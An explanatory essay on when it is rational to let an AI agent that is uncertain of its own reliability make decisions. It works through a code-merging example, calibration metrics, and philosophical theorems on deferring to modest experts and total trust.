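# When an AI system that doubts its own reliability should be allowed to decide

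## What decision authority is and how an AI can be unsure of itself

Decision authority is the power to choose an action and carry it out without another's approval. The person or body that holds it, called the principal, can keep it or delegate some of it to an agent. Hospitals delegate some decisions to junior doctors, investors delegate some to fund managers, and companies increasingly delegate some to AI systems that write software or audit medical records. Economists and decision theorists have long studied delegation. A particular case arises when the agent is an AI system that can estimate its own probability of being wrong, but nobody is sure how far to trust that estimate.

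In software development, for example, programmers who share code usually propose a change as a "pull request", which colleagues read and approve before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub, a company that hosts such code, offers a coding agent that writes changes on request. According to GitHub, this agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, and the user who asked for the change cannot approve it either. A separate tool reviews pull requests. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), each of its reviews includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this does not count toward the approvals required for a project. Administrators can also let the tool submit an approval that does count. This setting is off by default, and they can limit it to chosen files.

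GitHub doesn't let its own coding agent merge the changes it writes. A hypothetical agent with that power could either merge a change itself or send it to a human reviewer.

### Advising, acting subject to veto, and acting alone

An agent that advises makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. The coding agent marks its change "ready to merge" and a person decides whether to merge it. An agent that acts subject to veto goes ahead unless someone stops it. The coding agent posts notice that it will merge at noon tomorrow, and does so if no reviewer has objected by then. An agent that acts alone merges immediately, and people can at best undo the merge afterwards.

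Advice and action under veto differ in what happens when a reviewer does nothing. If the code stays as it was, she holds the authority, even if she rarely disagrees with the agent. If the change goes through, the agent holds the authority and she can only interrupt. GitHub's new setting is close to the boundary between the two. In a project that requires one approval, the tool's approval can replace a colleague's, though merging the change is still a separate step.

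*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale that sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue mainly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a much weaker one runs unsupervised on a narrow job. If they are right, as they seem to be, a high benchmark score does not by itself determine how much authority an agent should have.

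An AI system's level of authority also affects what it must do with its self-doubt. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a system deciding alone must estimate its uncertainty and adjust its choice accordingly, while one that assists a person, or decides jointly with one, must also convey that uncertainty in a form the person can use.

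Authority can also vary from case to case. The coding agent might merge changes to documentation but send every change to the payment code to a person. Or it might merge when its confidence is high and otherwise hand the decision back to a person, which is called deferral. With deferral, the agent's confidence determines who decides, so the accuracy of that confidence affects safety.

### Doubt about the facts, about oneself, and about what the principal wants

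Suppose the change deletes an old function from a program that handles bookings. The agent could be unsure about it for quite different reasons.

The agent may lack a fact it needs. The deletion is safe only if no outside program still calls the function, and the agent has no access to outside programs. It would lack this fact even if its record on such deletions were excellent and the request from the maintainer (the person in charge of the code) were perfectly clear.

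An AI system may have read every relevant file and have an argument from those files that a deletion is safe, yet still have reason to distrust the argument. Suppose its logs show that a third of its past deletions broke something, each after an equally convincing argument. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about one's own evidence or reasoning. In Hypoxia, a standard case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot reaches a conclusion about her flight and then learns that she may be short of oxygen, which can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She has learned nothing new about the aircraft or the route. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Roush, 2017) defines the general phenomenon as doubt about our ability to reach a favourable state such as true belief. Philosophers call an expert modest if it is unsure whether its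 own opinions are the ones to defer to.

The remaining doubt is about what the principal wants. Suppose an agent with a faultless record has established that the deletion will break the software of exactly two old customers. The maintainer asked it to "clean up the booking code", and neither another test nor better reasoning about the code will settle whether she minds about those two customers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) builds this distinction into a working design. The agent first rates on a three-point scale how much the request leaves open, then proposes an action and gives a separate confidence in it. The rating can lead the agent to ask the user a question. The confidence figure still combines doubt about the case with doubt about the agent.

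An agent's doubt about its own reliability is hard to separate from its uncertainty about the case, because the first should affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Roush describes one approach, which is to treat oneself as a measuring instrument and match one's confidence to one's expected reliability. If the coding agent's argument taken alone supports 95% confidence, but arguments of that sort have turned out right two times in three, its confidence should be about 67%. This correction is sensible, but a principal who sees only "67%" cannot tell whether the agent needs more information or the decision needs a better judge. The agent also has to estimate its reliability using the same reasoning it has cause to doubt, so a record that someone else keeps is better evidence than the agent's own impression of its performance.

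### Credences, payoffs and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, define a decision problem as a set of options, where each option has a payoff in every possible state of the world. The coding agent has two options, and for its purposes the world has two states. With invented payoffs:

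| Option | Change is sound | Change is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Merge now | +10 | −30 |
| Send to reviewer | +6 | −4 |

A sound change adds 10 units of value, a broken one subtracts 30, and a review subtracts 4. This example assumes for now that the reviewer catches every fault and never rejects good work.

The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the agent's credence in each state. If p is the agent's credence that the change is sound, merging is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30, and review is worth 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4. Merging has the higher expected value only when p exceeds 26/30, about 0.867. An agent that is 80% sure should therefore send the change to the reviewer (expected value 4) rather than merge it (expected value 2), even though the change is probably fine.

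Doubt about the facts and doubt about oneself both change p, while doubt about what the principal wants changes the payoffs. At p = 0.9, merging is worth 6 and review 5, so the agent should merge. But suppose the agent thinks the maintainer is equally likely to count a broken merge as a loss of 30 or 100. The expected loss is then 65, which lowers the value of merging to 2.5 and makes review the better choice, even though the agent is as sure of the code as before.

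### Calibration and discrimination

All this arithmetic takes p at face value. Whether anyone should do so depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the changes it calls 80% likely to be sound are sound. An agent is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its success rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures the excess by subtracting the success rate from the average estimate. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

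Researchers commonly report three measures.

The **Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a sound change as 1 and a broken one as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true credence gives the lowest expected score. If the true credence is q and the report is r, the expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q.

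**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures only calibration. To compute it, one sorts forecasts into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits the definition to Naeini and colleagues.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

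Here are ten invented changes, seven sound and three broken, with the forecasts of two agents.

| Change | Outcome | Constant agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | sound | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | sound | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | sound | 70% | 98% |
| 5 | sound | 70% | 97% |
| 6 | sound | 70% | 97% |
| 7 | broken | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | sound | 70% | 93% |
| 9 | broken | 70% | 92% |
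| 10 | broken | 70% | 90% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| **ECE** (ten equal bins) | | 0 | 0.26 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated because it gives every change a 70% chance of being sound, and 70% of them are. But its ratings don't help a person choose which changes to review. A reviewer with time for four of the ten might as well pick at random, and would find 1.2 of the three broken ones on average. The overconfident agent's average confidence is nearly 96%, which is far too high, but the four changes it rates lowest include all three broken ones. Of the 21 possible pairs of one sound and one broken change, it ranks only one pair in the wrong order, changes 7 and 8.

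With the payoffs from the earlier table, the constant agent earns a total of 30, because its confidence never reaches the threshold of 0.867 and all ten changes go to review. The overconfident agent clears the threshold every time and merges everything, for a total of −20. If the principal accepts both agents' ratings as stated, the overconfident agent is much more dangerous than the constant one. But suppose she has learned from earlier cases that changes the overconfident agent rates at 95% or less are usually bad. She lets it merge the six it rates highest and sends the other four to review. The total is now 54, against a best possible 58.

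Poor calibration can often be repaired from outside the system using a record of past cases, but poor discrimination is much harder to repair. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged (*PredictaBoard*, 2025). When Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, recalibrated a language model's confidence in its answers to olympiad mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008 but AUROC stayed at 0.72.

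*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls calibration and discrimination "fully orthogonal", which is a little too strong. An agent that gives some changes 90% confidence and others 50%, and is perfectly calibrated at both values, must discriminate between them to some extent. The constant agent combines perfect calibration with no discrimination only because it never varies its answer. The paper is right, though, that the Brier score mixes the two properties. In the table, the score favours the constant agent, which is less useful to a reviewer with limited time.

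AUROC ignores how serious different mistakes are, and for that reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) denies that any AUROC threshold can show that a model is useful. Servajean and Servajean stress that AUROC also partly reflects skill at the underlying task, because an agent that finds the task easy has more information for telling its successes from its failures. They prefer meta-d′, which adjusts for this. The adjustment is important for studying self-knowledge, but it matters less to a principal who only wants to know which changes to check, since a good ranking is useful for that whatever its source.

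### The alternative to the agent

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put the practical question well: if an agent is right in 80% of cases, can anyone identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person? They write the reliability of the whole arrangement as

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

where c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those, and h is the success rate of human review on the rest. The last term is easily forgotten. When the overconfident agent keeps its top six changes, c is 0.6 and a is 1. If reviewers handle the other four perfectly, R is 1. If they get half of them right, R is 0.8. Had the agent merged those four itself, it would have got one in four right, so review improves matters only if the reviewers do better than 25% on the same four changes. Their average over all changes is the wrong figure to use here. As Chatrath and colleagues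 observe, the cases that reach a reviewer under such a rule may be systematically harder than the rest.

Whether an AI is reliable enough to decide depends on who or what would decide otherwise, so no level of confidence or accuracy is high enough, or too low, in itself. Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected payoff of letting the agent choose with the expected payoff of the option the principal would pick given her own credences. In their example, one option pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other pays the reverse. The principal thinks the states equally likely, so either option is worth 0 to her. The agent's credence in the first state would be 0.8 if that state were actual, and its credence in the second would be 0.9 if the second were. The agent is never certain, but it would choose correctly in either state, so letting it choose is worth 1 to her.

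The alternative to letting an AI decide may be an automatic test rather than a careful person, or a queue in which a known fault sits for a month because no reviewer is free. Involving a person also sometimes makes things worse. Feng and colleagues give the example of material so complex that the user introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

The payoff table assumed that the reviewer catches every broken change. If a hurried reviewer catches only half of them, and review still lowers the payoff by 4, a broken change sent to review has an average payoff of −19. The confidence above which merging is the better choice then drops from 0.867 to 0.733. For the change that the agent is 80% sure of, the expected payoff of review falls from 4 to 1 while that of merging stays at 2, so the agent should now merge.

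## When it is rational to let a self-doubting expert decide

Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent that is never certain which state it is in, yet the principal does better by letting it choose. Under the best-known philosophical account of deference, it is impossible to defer to such an expert, even though people often rely on doctors and engineers who doubt their own judgment. Repairing the account leads to an exact condition for handing over decisions.

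### Adopting the expert's credences

Suppose a supplier runs one of two versions of a coding agent and tells nobody, including the agent, which one it is. Version A uses the current format of the bookings database, so its changes to the database are correct. Version B uses an old format, so its changes are broken. The principal thinks the two versions are equally likely to be running. If version A is running, it is 90% sure that it is version A, and if version B is running, it is 80% sure that it is version B. The expert is whichever version is running. It is modest because each version gives some probability to being the other one, and so to the expert's credences being different from its own.

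The obvious way to defer to an expert is to adopt its credences on learning what they are. Write π for the principal's credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The Reflection principle then says that, for every proposition q and every set of credences ρ the expert might have,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

Now let ρ be version A's credences, and let q be the proposition that the expert's credences are ρ, which here amounts to version A's running. Two lines produce a contradiction:

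π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ) = 0.9, by Reflection;

π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = 1, by the laws of probability.

Any figure below 1 in the first line would cause the same problem. So nobody can obey Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. David Lewis noted this tension in 1980, and *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) starts from it.

The usual repair is a principle called New Reflection. It tells the principal to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that it was the expert:

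π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

The change is reasonable because when the principal supposes that version A is running, she supposes something that version A itself doesn't know, and it would be odd to ignore that difference. If version A learned that it was running, it would be certain of it too, and the contradiction would disappear.

But New Reflection barely constrains the credences the expert actually has, and an agent acts on those. Suppose instead that version A, when running, gives only 0.2 to being version A, and version B, when running, gives only 0.2 to being version B, so each thinks it is probably the other. Each would still be certain of the truth if told which version is running, so a principal with even credences satisfies New Reflection. Now suppose the agent has to choose between a bet that pays 1 if A is running and −1 if B is, and a second bet that pays the reverse. Version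 A values the first bet at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it takes the second and loses. Version B takes the first and also loses. The principal is therefore certain to lose 1 if she delegates the choice, while either bet has an expected value of 0 if she picks it herself. Dorst and colleagues call such an agent an anti-expert, and a theory on which she counts as deferring to it is incomplete.

### Preferring the expert's decisions

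Their own proposal defines valuing an expert in terms of decisions. A principal values an expert when, for any set of options, she expects at least as high a payoff from the expert's choice as from any option she could pick herself. If S is the payoff of whatever the expert chooses, this means Eπ[S] ≥ Eπ[O] for every option O in every decision problem, where Eπ is the expected value by the principal's credences. The definition assumes that the expert and the principal care about the same payoffs.

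The agent that is 90% sure it is version A when it is A, and 80% sure it is version B when it is B, could also face the earlier choice between merging a change and sending it to review. With the same payoffs as before, merging is better only if the credence that the change is sound is above 0.867. Version A is 90% sure that the change is sound and merges it, for a gain of 10. Version B has a credence of 0.2 that the change is sound and sends it to review, for a loss of 4. Delegation is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3 to the principal. If she decides for herself with even credences, merging is worth −10 and review is worth 1, so she gains 2 by delegating, even though the agent isn't sure which version it is.

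The agent's doubt can still reduce the value of delegating to it. If merging a broken change loses 100 instead of 30, the threshold rises to 0.96, which is above version A's confidence. Both versions now choose review, so delegation is worth 1 to her, the same as her own choice. Delegating to an agent that knew its version for certain would have been worth 3.

A principal choosing between two options never does worse by delegating to this agent than by deciding herself, whatever the payoffs. Suppose the first option is better if version A is running and the second is better if version B is. The first option then has the higher expected value when the credence that A is running exceeds some threshold. The agent's credence in A is 0.9 if A is running and 0.2 if B is, and the principal's is 0.5. If the threshold is below 0.5, the principal would pick the first option. Version A would also pick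 it, correctly, while version B would either make the same mistake as the principal or pick the second option, which is better in that case. If the threshold is above 0.5, the same argument works with the versions swapped.

A simpler test, whether the expert's credence matches the principal's on average, gives the wrong result for both this agent and the anti-expert. The principal expects this agent's credence in A to be ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55, but her own is 0.5, so the agent fails. The anti-expert passes because its average credence is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5.

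Valuing an expert is a weaker requirement than Reflection but a stronger one than New Reflection. If the expert is certain of its own standing, valuing it is equivalent to reflecting it, so the older theory still holds as a special case.

### Total trust

No one can check every possible decision, so it would help to have a condition on credences alone. Dorst had earlier proposed one, called Trust, in *Evidence*. In its simplest form, Trust requires that if the principal learns that the expert's credence in a proposition is at least t, her own credence becomes at least t. The full version extends this to conditional credences. Modest experts can meet this condition. Such an expert might not know that its own credence is at least t, but learning this would plausibly raise its credence further, so the principal can also adopt a credence of at least t without contradiction.

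Dorst conjectured that Trust is equivalent to valuing the expert. The later joint paper refutes this with a three-state example that two of its authors found by computer.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's credences if state 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's credences if state 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
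| Expert's credences if state 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a bet | 29 | −3 | −13 |

The principal trusts this expert about every proposition, but she should turn down the bet herself rather than let the expert decide. The expert would accept it in all three states, with expected payoffs of 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6, but by the principal's own credences the bet is worth −0.26.

The remedy is to cover quantities as well as propositions. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on the state, such as a payoff or a number of failed bookings, and let e be the expert's estimate of X, meaning its expected value by the expert's credences. The principal totally trusts the expert if, for every X and every threshold t that the estimate might reach,

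Eπ[X | e ≥ t] ≥ t.

A proposition is a special case of a quantity, with value 1 if true and 0 if false. In the three-state example, let X be the payoff of the bet and t be 0.3. The expert's estimate is at least 0.3 in every state, so the principal learns nothing from hearing that it is. Her estimate stays at −0.26, which is below 0.3, so total trust fails, as it should.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal values an expert if and only if she totally trusts it. One direction needs only a choice between two options. Suppose total trust fails, so that for some X and t the principal, on learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, expects only a, which is less than t. Let the options be X and a fixed amount s. Set s below t but above a, and also above any estimate the expert might have that falls short of t. With finitely many states there is always room for such a number. The expert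 takes X when its estimate is at least t and takes s otherwise. If m is the principal's probability that the estimate reaches t, delegation is worth

m·a + (1 − m)·s,

which is less than s. She could have had s by choosing it herself, so she doesn't value the expert.

With the anti-expert, for instance, let X be 1 if version A is running and 0 if version B is. The agent's estimate of X reaches 0.8 only when B is running. Offered a choice between X and a certain 0.5, the agent takes X only when X is 0. Delegating has an expected value of 0.25, half of what the principal could have secured by taking the certain 0.5.

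For the other direction, suppose the principal expects some option O to do better than delegation. In each state, the expert estimates how much better its own choice would do than "whatever the expert chooses". This margin needn't be zero, because a modest expert thinks the expert's choice might differ from its own. If the margin is zero or negative in every state, the expert always expects O to do no better than delegation. But the principal expects O to do better, which violates total trust.

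Suppose the margin is positive in some state. Let r be the largest margin, K the option the expert chooses in the state where the margin is r, and X the payoff of K minus the payoff of delegation. Leaving ties aside, the expert's estimate of X can reach r only in states where it chooses K. If the estimate reached r in a state where the expert chose another option, the expert would prefer that option to K, so the margin there would exceed r, contradicting the choice of r as the largest. But wherever the expert chooses K, delegation delivers K, so X is zero. A principal who learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least r therefore expects X to be zero, which is less than r, so total trust fails again.

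The theorem also shows how much a principal concedes when she delegates without restriction. If she is certain of some fact, an expert she totally trusts must be certain of it too. Otherwise she might learn that its credence is at most 0.6, say, and her own would remain at 1. So the expert has to know everything she knows. It is no surprise that Herrmann and colleagues consider total trust rare in practice. (Total trust also restricts how the expert's own doubts fit together.)

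### Accuracy, and why the Brier score is not enough

A second equivalence links trust to accuracy. According to Dorst and colleagues, a principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if she expects its estimate to be at least as accurate as her own under every proper way of scoring estimates. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) proves this directly for scores that assess all of an expert's estimates together.

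Accuracy and good decisions go together because a proper score adds up losses on bets. Suppose someone offers an agent tickets at every price t between 0 and 1, each paying 1 if a change is sound. An agent with credence p that the change is sound buys every ticket priced below p. If the change is sound, the agent misses a profit of 1 − t on each ticket priced above p, and these missed profits add up to (1 − p)²/2. If the change is broken, it loses t on each ticket it bought, which adds up to p²/2. Doubling either total gives the Brier score for that outcome. Other proper scores add up the same losses but weight some prices more than others. Molinari's proof uses a score explicitly built this way, from the stakes on all the gambles that a forecaster wrongly accepts or refuses.

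An expert that the principal expects to win on every proper score must do at least as well as she does at every price. An expert that wins only on the Brier score does better on average across prices, and may do worse at the price that matters to her. One of Dorst and colleagues' examples fits the merging decision well:

| | Sound | Broken, but looks routine | Obviously broken |
|---|---|---|---|
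| Principal's probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Agent's credence that the change is sound | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The principal's credence that the change is sound is 0.4, so her expected Brier score is 0.24. She expects the agent to score 0.165, which is better. But the agent merges whenever it is 90% confident, and only 80% of those changes are sound. With the original payoffs, delegation is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, while sending everything to review is worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. She should therefore keep the decision, even though she expects the agent to forecast better than she does.

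Scoring more quantities doesn't solve the problem. Richard Pettigrew gave an example in which the expert has a lower expected squared error than the principal on every quantity. The principal's credence in one proposition is 0.2, and the expert's is always at least 0.4. If the proposition is that a program has a fault, the expert would always pay 0.3 for insurance that pays 1 if the fault exists, and the principal would expect to lose 0.1 each time.

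Some philosophers defend the Brier score as the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, expecting an expert to be more accurate does not guarantee that its decisions will be better. Dorst and colleagues treat this as a reason to accept many measures. A principal with a particular job in mind can avoid the dispute, because the job's payoffs determine which thresholds matter.

Benjamin Levinstein showed in 2019 that, if the scores cover only the truth of propositions, expecting the expert to do better than the principal on every score is equivalent to the simple threshold condition on propositions. The bet with payoffs of 29, −3 and −13 shows that this condition is too weak. Tests that compare an AI's confidence with whether its answers are correct also score only propositions, so even a system that did better than the principal on every such score might make worse decisions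 than she would when the possible outcomes differ in size.

### Trusting an expert about some questions

People seldom want an expert to decide everything. They trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about share prices. Local trust is total trust restricted to certain quantities. It requires that learning the expert's estimate is at least t brings the principal's estimate to at least t, and that learning it is at most t brings the principal's estimate to at most t. Under total trust, the second condition follows from applying the first to the negative of each quantity.

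The essay *Local Trust* describes a forecaster who gives one of four forecasts, and a listener who knows how good each of them is.

| Forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Listener's credence in rain on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before any forecast, the listener's credence in rain is 40%. A forecast of 75% moves him only to 70%, so he doesn't adopt her forecast as Reflection requires. He still trusts her, because if he learns only that her forecast is 75% or higher, his credence becomes exactly 75%. The rare forecasts of 100% make up for the overconfident ones. Trust that covers only some questions is therefore weaker than Reflection, even when the forecaster is not modest but entirely sure of her own standing.

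Suppose someone offers the listener a ticket that costs 72 and pays 100 if it rains. With no forecast, he declines, and his expected gain is zero. If he lets the forecaster decide, she buys on forecasts of 75% and 100%. He expects to lose 2 when the forecast is 75% and gain 28 when it is 100%, so his overall expected gain is 1.20 after weighting by how often each forecast occurs. If he hears the forecast and decides for himself, he buys only at 100%, and his expected gain is 1.87.

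So delegating is better than deciding alone, and hearing the forecast before deciding is better still. At a price of 75, the gain from delegation disappears. If the forecaster never said 100%, delegation would lose money at any price between 70 and 75.

When the agent is underconfident, the principal can gain even more by hearing its credence and then deciding herself. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal begins with a credence of 0.5 in rain. The agent's credence will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is sure that it will rain if the agent's credence is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4. She should let the agent decide on any bet about rain rather than decide without knowing its credence. But if a ticket that pays 100 for rain costs 90, the agent always refuses it. If she hears the agent's credence first, she buys the ticket whenever that credence is 0.6, for an expected gain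 of 5.

Hearing an expert's credences and then deciding has at least as high an expected value as delegating, provided that hearing them takes no time or effort and the principal responds to them correctly, because she can always make the choice the expert would have made. Any reason to let an AI act alone must therefore come from something this model leaves out. A reviewer may have no time to read a thousand confidence figures a day, or she may correct them badly. The listener knew that 75% meant 70%, but someone who only suspects that a forecaster is overconfident, and treats every 75% as 40%, might do better by delegating.

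The theory of local trust is less complete than the global theory. Dorst and colleagues proved that valuing an expert on a question implies trusting it on that question, but they only conjectured the converse. The converse holds for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain, because a choice among any number of options breaks down into bets at different prices.

### What the theorem assumes

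The proofs assume a finite number of possible states. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, shows that without this assumption the equivalence between valuing and total trust fails in both directions. In one case, a fair coin is flipped until it lands tails, and the options are bets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Bet i pays 2ⁱ if the coin needs more than i flips and nothing otherwise. When the coin needs exactly i flips, the expert learns only that it needs at least i. By its own credences, the expert can then do no better than choose bet i, which pays nothing, so an expert who always chooses this way never wins. A principal who picks any one bet in advance has a positive expected gain, so she shouldn't delegate to this expert even though she totally trusts it. Weatherson concedes, though, that such models may be of little use because their payoffs have no upper limit. The need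 for a finite number of states is a small worry for a principal deciding who should merge code.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has precise credences, which is a more serious restriction. A principal who has barely used an AI system may have no definite probability that it is reliable. Some philosophers represent such a person by a set of probability functions rather than one. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) describes a strange effect that evidence can have on such a person. Suppose you know that a coin is fair and know nothing about some claim. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over both faces of the coin. On the heads side they write either the claim or its denial, whichever is true, and on the tails side they write the other. Before the toss, a bet that wins 100 on heads and loses 90 on tails is clearly worth taking. After the toss, you see which answer landed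 face up. The coin landed heads only if that answer is true, and you have no definite probability that it is. Common decision rules for imprecise credences now permit you to accept the bet or refuse it, and they therefore permit you to pay a small sum beforehand to avoid looking.

Molinari offers two versions of total trust for imprecise credences, and the stronger one still allows for modest experts. But people can defer to their better-informed selves by these standards and still be permitted to pay to avoid the information. In *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, Molinari (2024) tries to base deference on better decisions for these credences too, though one of the two principles the paper defends, Identity Reflection, rules out modest experts. The close connection between trusting an expert and delegating to it is therefore not yet established for imprecise credences.

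The theorem assumes not only shared values but also that the expert acts on its credences by maximising expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently across contexts, and they treat the result as a benchmark. If an AI reports 60% confidence but acts as if it were certain, trusting its reports does not justify letting it act.

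Finally, the options have to be the same whatever the expert believes. Dorst and colleagues discuss results by Timothy Williamson and Nilanjan Das that show what can happen when they aren't. The principal values the earlier agent, which is 90% sure of itself as version A and 80% sure as version B. Suppose a seller can read the agent's credences and offers it a ticket that pays 1 if version A is running, always at the highest price the agent will accept. Version A pays 0.9 and gains 0.1. Version B pays 0.2 and gets nothing back. The principal expects to lose 0.05 per ticket. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a ticket at 0.9 and a ticket at 0.2 are different options. But an AI agent that buys things on someone's behalf may well deal with sellers who adjust their prices to its confidence.

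## How an AI's self-doubt must be structured for delegation to be safe

Both of the two-version agents in the earlier examples doubted themselves, but the principal could safely delegate to only one of them. The other agent, the anti-expert, always thought it was probably the version it wasn't. Dorst and colleagues prove a theorem that gives an exact condition for distinguishing these two kinds of self-doubt. Checking total trust directly means considering every quantity and every threshold, whereas checking this condition requires only the credences the expert might have and some linear equations.

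### The condition

A candidate is a set of credences that the expert might have. Two versions of the coding agent give two candidates, version A's credences and version B's.

A candidate's informed credences are the ones it would have after learning that it was the expert. If version A learned that version A was running, it would be certain of that, but not necessarily of anything else. An agent that learned it was the expert might still be only 95% sure that deleting a function was safe, because some outside program could be calling it.

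A candidate is modestly informed if its credences are a weighted average of its own informed credences and the credences of the other candidates that it thinks might be the expert. The other candidates' credences are included as they are, with all their doubts. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so an average of two numbers can't fall outside the range between them. The same weights must also work for every proposition.

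According to the theorem, a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if every candidate she considers possible is modestly informed and her own credences are an average of the candidates'. Write Pᵢ for the credences of candidate i, P̂ᵢ for its informed credences and π for the principal's. The two requirements are then

Pᵢ = wᵢ·P̂ᵢ + Σ wⱼ·Pⱼ, summing over the rivals j that candidate i considers possible;

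π = Σ vᵢ·Pᵢ, summing over the candidates that the principal considers possible.

The trustworthy two-version agent is modestly informed. Version A's credence that A is running is 0.9, which is a weighted average of its informed credence, 1, and version B's credence, 0.2 (0.9 = ⅞ × 1 + ⅛ × 0.2). Version B's credence of 0.2 is also a weighted average of its informed credence, 0, and version A's credence, 0.9 (0.2 = 7/9 × 0 + 2/9 × 0.9). The anti-expert is not modestly informed. Its version A has a credence of only 0.2 that A is running, which can't be an average of its informed credence, 1, and version B's credence, 0.8, because it is lower than both.

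The requirement that the principal's credences be an average of the agent's possible credences matters too. Her credence of 0.5 meets it because it lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose instead that she were 95% sure that version A was running, and had to accept or refuse a bet that gains 1 if it is and loses 12 if it isn't. She values the bet at 0.35, but version A values it at −0.3 and version B at −9.4, so the agent always refuses, and she expects to do better by deciding herself. The earlier bet with payoffs of 29, −3 and −13 went wrong for the same reason. All three candidates in that example are modestly informed, but each expects to gain from the bet while the principal expects to lose, so her credences can't be an average of theirs.

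This second requirement also rules out an agent that is merely stubborn. An agent that gives every change a 95% chance of being sound offers only one candidate, so it has no self-doubt that could be badly structured. But a principal can totally trust it about a change only if she is already 95% sure that the change is sound.

### Two experts that differ by one sixteenth

Dorst and colleagues illustrate the condition with a pair of experts. Suppose the supplier now runs one of three versions of the coding agent, and each version has credences about which one is running. The two experts differ only in version 2, and they are named "balanced" and "lopsided" for that difference.

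| Version running | Credence in version 1 | Credence in version 2 | Credence in version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (both experts) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 (balanced expert) | 5/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 |
| 2 (lopsided expert) | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| 3 (both experts) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If version 2 learned that it was running, it would have credences (0, 1, 0). For the balanced expert,

(5/16, 8/16, 3/16) = 7/12 × (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) + 1/3 × (0, 1, 0) + 1/12 × (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

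All the weights are positive, so version 2 is modestly informed. (The weights needn't match the probabilities that version 2 gives to each version. Its credence that version 1 is running is 5/16, but version 1's opinions get a weight of 7/12.) Versions 1 and 3 are also modestly informed, and a principal who thinks the three versions are equally likely can totally trust this expert.

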